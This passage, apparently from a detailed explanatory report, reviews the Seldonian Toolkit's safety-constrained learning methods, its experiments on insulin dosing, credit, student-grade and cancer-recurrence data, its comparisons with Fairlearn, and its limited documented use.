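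A second reward counts only the readings below the target. Under the old policy it averaged about −5.4 over 5,000 simulated days, so the constraint requires the new policy to average at least −5.4, with δ = 0.05. This only roughly matches the developers' description of the constraint as making hypoglycemia less common. One reading of 50 lowers the reward as much as eight readings of 70, so a policy could satisfy the constraint with fewer severe lows and more mild ones. The −5.4 is also an estimate, and δ does not account for its error.

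#### Testing a policy without using it

The Engine uses data from days when the patient followed the old policy to estimate how the new one would perform, because nobody should test an unproven policy's safety on a patient. This is the default for all its policy constraints, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.NewPolicyPerformanceBaseNode* page. The method, called importance sampling, weights each past day by the probability that the new policy would have chosen that day's settings, divided by the probability that the old policy would have. Days outside the new square get a weight of 0, and days inside it get a weight of 3, because the new policy spreads the same total probability over a third of the area.

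The basic version of this estimate is noisy because it depends on how many days fall inside the new square. The developers used a variant by Thomas and Brunskill that corrects for this. With two uniform squares, the variant reduces to the plain average over the days inside the new square. If half of 2,500 days are safety data, about 417 of those 1,250 days count toward the test.

Gradient descent doesn't work here because moving the square slightly usually leaves the same days inside it, so the estimate doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The developers instead used CMA-ES with a barrier function, although the Engine overview still says that barrier functions work only for supervised learning.

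#### Results

The developers ran 100 trials at each of ten dataset sizes and tested every policy that the Engine returned on 2,000 new simulated days. The Engine began to return policies with about 15 days of data, and with fewer than 50 days its policies did better on the main reward than the doctor's original ranges. None of the returned policies violated the constraint. An otherwise identical algorithm without the constraint or the safety test sometimes produced policies that violated it, even with 100 days of data. The constraint did not reduce performance, which is unsurprising because avoiding hypoglycemia is also a large part of the main reward.

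Zero violations in 100 trials is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3%, so the result supports the 5% limit where the Engine returned a policy in every trial. The Engine needed about 1,000 days of data to do that, or nearly three years of data from one patient. The evidence is weaker for small datasets. With 15 days of data, the safety data contain seven or eight days, of which two or three are likely to fall inside the new square. The *t*-test's bell-curve assumption is hard to defend with so few values. The developers call the example a proof of concept and warn patients not to use it to change their own treatment.

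### Where the guarantee breaks

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones, which is hard to ensure in medicine. Adult#008 never changes, but a real patient gains weight, gets ill or starts to exercise. A policy that passed on last year's data may then be unsafe. The Seldonian Toolkit's general overview gives the example of a self-driving car whose parts wear out. Users therefore have to keep monitoring a model after they deploy it.

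The developers consider reinforcement learning especially vulnerable to corrupted data. For example, importance sampling divides by the old policy's recorded probability for each action, so changing one entry in the file from 0.25 to 0.0025 multiplies that step's weight by 100. A few such entries can dominate the estimate.

Running the Engine repeatedly also raises the risk of getting a bad model. The Engine trains on a fixed dataset and can't update a model as new records arrive, so a lender who wants a current model has to run it again. With δ = 0.05 and a new run every month, the chance of getting at least one bad model within a year can be as high as 60%, or 46% if every run uses new, independent data. The lender can keep the yearly risk at or below 5% by dividing δ by 12, but this widens the intervals and leads to more NSF results.

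The limit of *k*δ for *k* runs on the same safety data holds if the user learns only that a model failed before trying another. But the Engine can also print the upper bounds from a failed test. A user who adjusts the settings to lower those bounds is training on the safety data by hand, and *k*δ no longer limits the risk. Users can avoid this by experimenting with settings on the candidate data and running the safety test once, at the end.

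## What experiments show and who has used the toolkit

The Experiments library runs the Engine hundreds of times to estimate how often the Engine would return a bad model and how much data it needs to return a model reliably. A lender can't learn either from a single run, which returns one model or none.

### The three plots

The library trains models on datasets of increasing size and draws three plots against the amount of data:

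- **Performance:** how good the returned models are, for example their accuracy.
- **Solution rate:** how often the Engine returns a model instead of NSF.
- **Failure rate:** how often a model that passed the safety test breaks the constraint anyway. A dotted line marks δ, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *experiments.generate_plots.SupervisedPlotGenerator* page.

Hoag and colleagues illustrate the plots with invented house prices. The model predicts a price from the size of the house, and the constraint requires similar accuracy in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model that violated the constraint. The Engine returned nothing until it had about 1,000 records. After that, its models were less accurate than linear regression's but never violated the constraint. Hoag and colleagues picked this example to make the trade-offs visible, and they cite earlier work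 in which fair models were often about as accurate as ordinary ones.

### A dataset in place of the population

Checking whether a model really breaks a constraint would require data on the whole population, so the library treats the user's dataset as the population. For each trial, it creates a new dataset of the same size by picking records at random with replacement (bootstrap resampling), so some records appear several times and others not at all. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's overview of experiments, a run on 10% of the data uses the first 10% of that trial's records. The library then checks any model the run returns against the original dataset. For reinforcement learning, it generates new data with the old policy instead of resampling.

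Resampling is a sound way to test the algorithm because each resampled dataset is a true random sample from a population whose members are all on file. It is less reliable for predicting how a model would perform on real applicants. A resampled dataset of 1,000 records contains about 632 different people on average, so a model trained on all of it has its accuracy checked on a group that includes those same people, who make up about 63% of the total. This makes the model look more accurate than it would be on new applicants. Any bias in the original dataset also carries over into every trial.

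In Tutorial D, the developers describe the failure rate in two ways. In their outline of the experiment, they divide the number of bad models by the number of runs that returned a model, but in their notes on the plots they count runs that ended in NSF as safe, which implies dividing by all runs. Only the second rate is comparable with δ. Users can calculate both because the library records whether each trial's model passed the safety test and whether it later failed.

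### The German credit experiment

Tutorial D's main experiment applies the lender's disparate impact rule, with its limit of 0.9 and δ = 0.05, to the German credit records. The Seldonian Toolkit's developers turned the 20 original attributes into 59 numerical columns and used 60% of the records as safety data. They ran 50 trials at each of 15 dataset sizes, from 1 to 1,000 people, or 750 runs of the Engine in total. The comparison takes five to ten minutes on a laptop.

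The experiment compared the Engine with ordinary logistic regression, a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.5, and four versions of a model from Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness library. The Engine's models never violated the constraint, and their performance approached that of ordinary logistic regression as the dataset grew toward 1,000 people. Logistic regression and all four Fairlearn models needed less data to return a model but often violated the constraint. Even with all the data, the Engine sometimes returned "No Solution Found" (NSF) instead of a model.

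Zero failures in 50 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so the result at any one dataset size does not quite establish the 5% limit. Pooling the 15 sizes does not fix this, because the smaller datasets in each trial are the first part of the larger ones, so their results are not independent. Many runs on small datasets also ended in NSF, which cannot count as a failure.

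The developers attribute the remaining NSF results to a shortage of data, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the safety data contain 300 men and 300 women, and the model's positive rate is 30% for both. The model then passes the *t*-test only if its predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.12 or less within each sex, which is hard to achieve for a model meant to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. If the Engine tested yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities, the lender would need about 4,200 people of each sex in the safety data to pass, even if the observed rates were identical.

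#### Matching Fairlearn's definition

Fairlearn could not enforce exactly the same rule in this experiment because it compares each group with the average for everyone, while the tutorial's constraint compares men with women. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and a model flags 27% of the men and 33% of the women. The men's rate is 0.9 times the overall average of 30%, which meets a limit of 0.9 under Fairlearn's definition. But it is only 0.82 times the women's rate, which violates the tutorial's constraint.

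The developers therefore repeated the experiment with the Engine's constraint rewritten to match Fairlearn's. The results were very similar, and Fairlearn's models were still frequently unfair, which rules out the mismatch as the main explanation. The developers also ran a version with equalized odds, which required the gaps in false positive and false negative rates to total at most 0.2. They show the plots for this version without describing them, and write in their summary that the other models often violate the constraints "for some definitions of fairness".

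### A larger test with artificial data

University of Massachusetts' *Plotting*, on the group's older site, reports a test with far more trials. The group ran its earlier code 1,000 times at each dataset size from 32 to 65,536 records, using the straight-line problem from Tutorial C with the same two limits on the model's error and δ = 0.1 for each. Because the data were artificial, the group could generate about 6.5 million new records to check the models instead of resampling old ones. The failure rate never rose above 0.5%, far below the 10% limit.

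A bad model gets through only if candidate selection chooses one and the safety test then misses it. Candidate selection rarely chooses a bad model because its doubled margin keeps the search well inside the limits. A failure rate near zero is therefore good for users but is only weak evidence that the *t*-test's own error rate is correct. Giguere tested that error rate more directly by checking the bounds on the COMPAS data.

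The solution rate leveled off at around 80%, even with tens of thousands of records. The group leaves open whether this algorithm would ever reach 100%, but a rough calculation suggests that it would not on this problem. Optimizing for accuracy moves the model toward the lower limit until it reaches the doubled margin, while the safety test requires only a single margin. The extra margin allows for random error in the safety data, but both shrink at the same rate as the dataset grows, so the chance of failing the test stays at about 21%. Constraints that combine several intervals have a larger extra margin, which may be why the toolkit reached a solution rate of 100% when predicting student grades.

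### The student-grades experiment

In the toolkit's *Tutorial E*, the developers repeated an experiment from the 2019 *Science* paper. The model uses nine entrance exam scores to predict whether a student's grade point average will be at least 3.0. The developers tested five definitions of fairness separately, each with δ = 0.05.

| Definition | Requirement for men and women |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Each positive rate is at least 0.8 times the other |
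| Demographic parity | Positive rates differ by at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Gaps in false negative and false positive rates add up to at most 0.35 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates differ by at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates differ by at most 0.2 |

The developers did not replicate the 2019 experiment exactly. They used logistic regression and gradient descent, while the 2019 paper used a linear classifier and a gradient-free search. They ran 50 trials at each size instead of 250. They also left out the paper's fully Seldonian algorithm, because the toolkit "currently only supports quasi-Seldonian algorithms".

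For all five definitions, the Engine needed the most data and was the only method whose models satisfied the constraint at every dataset size. It needed slightly less data than the 2019 algorithm to reach its best accuracy and a solution rate of 100%. The developers attribute this to the different search method.

Fairlearn's accuracy changed much more. In 2019, models from version 0.2.0 never reached the best accuracy. The developers could not run that version on the Python versions the toolkit needs, so they used version 0.7.0, which came close to the best accuracy with almost any amount of data. The 2019 accuracy results are a poor guide to newer versions of Fairlearn, which have the advantage when data are scarce. The new models still violated the constraints and, for most dataset sizes, broke the disparate impact rule with high probability.

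The accuracy and failure plots may also measure different things. The developers calculated accuracy from yes-or-no predictions, but by default the library checks constraints with the parse tree, which almost certainly averages probabilities. If they kept that default, the failure plots do not show whether the yes-or-no predictions met the constraints.

### Is the comparison with Fairlearn fair?

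Hoag and colleagues, who developed the Seldonian Toolkit, note that Fairlearn has no safety test and cannot return "No Solution Found". They call Fairlearn's violations "not surprising" because its models have no guarantee about unseen data. They included Fairlearn so that engineers could weigh a guarantee against the accuracy lost and the extra data needed. They also cite two literature reviews that, by their account, found no methods with high-confidence guarantees other than Seldonian ones.

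That is a reasonable answer for someone choosing between the two libraries as they are. A lender who trains a model with Fairlearn and puts it straight into use runs the risk shown in the plots. But the experiments can't separate the effects of the Engine's training method and its safety test. A model trained to meet a limit exactly on its training data will often violate it slightly on new data, and a safety test would reject many such models.

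A closer comparison would put Fairlearn's models through the same safety test, then compare how often each method passes and how accurate the passing models are. The Engine's safety test already accepts outside models. Fairlearn might do well, particularly if the user gave it a stricter limit than the one in the test. Neither tutorial includes this comparison, so the experiments show the value of testing models before use, but not that the Engine trains better ones.

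### Student projects

The best-documented users outside the development team are six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts. Hoag and colleagues reported in 2023 that the groups were applying the toolkit to different problems and giving feedback.

The university's Autonomous Learning Lab also held a competition from 8 March to 21 April 2023, with $600 in prizes, according to AllHackathons' *Seldonian Toolkit Competition*. Undergraduate and graduate students in the US and Canada could enter, whatever their field, and choose their own data. The organizers expected the most successful teams to spend at least three to five hours a week on their projects. They selected two winners.

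Sahil Yerawar, Pranay Reddy and Varad Pimpalkhute used a dataset of 32,593 students to predict who would pass courses at the Open University in Britain. In an example on the Seldonian Toolkit's site, they describe testing disparate impact and equalized odds for each of gender, disability and higher education. They ran 50 trials and compared the Engine with logistic regression and a random classifier. They discuss only the results for higher education. In those results, the Engine's models always met the constraint, while logistic regression violated it very often and performed about as well as the Engine's models.

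The other winner, Derek Lacy, predicted whether breast cancer would return, using records of 286 patients. The model had to work similarly well for patients before and after menopause. Lacy's example on the Seldonian Toolkit's site tests two rules, one for accuracy and one for false negative rates (how often the model misses a recurrence). Under each rule, the lower of the two groups' rates had to be within 20%, 10% or 5% of the higher one. Each of the six combinations of rule and limit was tested with δ = 0.05, in 50 trials at each of 15 dataset sizes.

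The Engine's models never violated either rule. Under the accuracy rule, they were less accurate than logistic regression but were still improving when all the data had been used. Logistic regression clearly broke this rule at the 10% and 5% limits. Lacy reports no clear violation at 20%, so at that limit the constraint seems to have reduced accuracy without preventing much.

The false negative results may be weaker than they look. Lacy found that the Engine began to return models at around 100 patients, with accuracy very similar to logistic regression. The tutorials' usual split would put 60 of those patients in the safety test, and only those whose cancer returned count toward a false negative rate. With so few people, it is very hard to show that two rates are within 5% of each other unless the model gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

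The rule compares false negative rates between the two groups, so a model that predicted no recurrence for every patient would satisfy it while missing every recurrence. Such a model could also look accurate if most patients had no recurrence. Lacy reports no false negative rates that would rule this out. A doctor using the toolkit to predict recurrence should add a constraint that limits the false negative rate. Lacy also calls the rule "equalized odds" in one place, but it leaves out false positives, so it is a version of equal opportunity.

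### Teaching, research and outside use

Thomas's undergraduate machine learning course at the University of Massachusetts covers the toolkit's subject. About a third of it deals with real-world concerns such as ethics, safety and fairness, according to University of Massachusetts' *COMPSCI 389* (2025), the fall 2025 course page. University of Massachusetts' *COMPSCI 389* (2026), the page for the following spring, lists two early assignments without describing them. Neither course description mentions the toolkit, so the course is not evidence that students still use it.

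Recent research has used the ideas behind the toolkit more visibly than the software itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same sequence of candidate selection and safety test to a method for training AI models on people's judgments. It cites four earlier works for this structure, including the 2019 *Science* paper but not the paper on the toolkit.

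*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) treats Seldonian algorithms as an alternative to its own method. It objects that they can certify a model they return but can't regulate a model trained by another algorithm. The Engine's safety test can only accept or reject such a model.

No company, hospital or government agency has been documented using the toolkit to make real decisions. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example use cases* page lists lending, hiring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and facial recognition for identifying criminals, but only as "potential" business uses. The project's home page names no organization that has adopted the software. Private use is possible, since anyone can install the package without telling the developers. No public results show how a model from the toolkit performed on people who were not in the original dataset.
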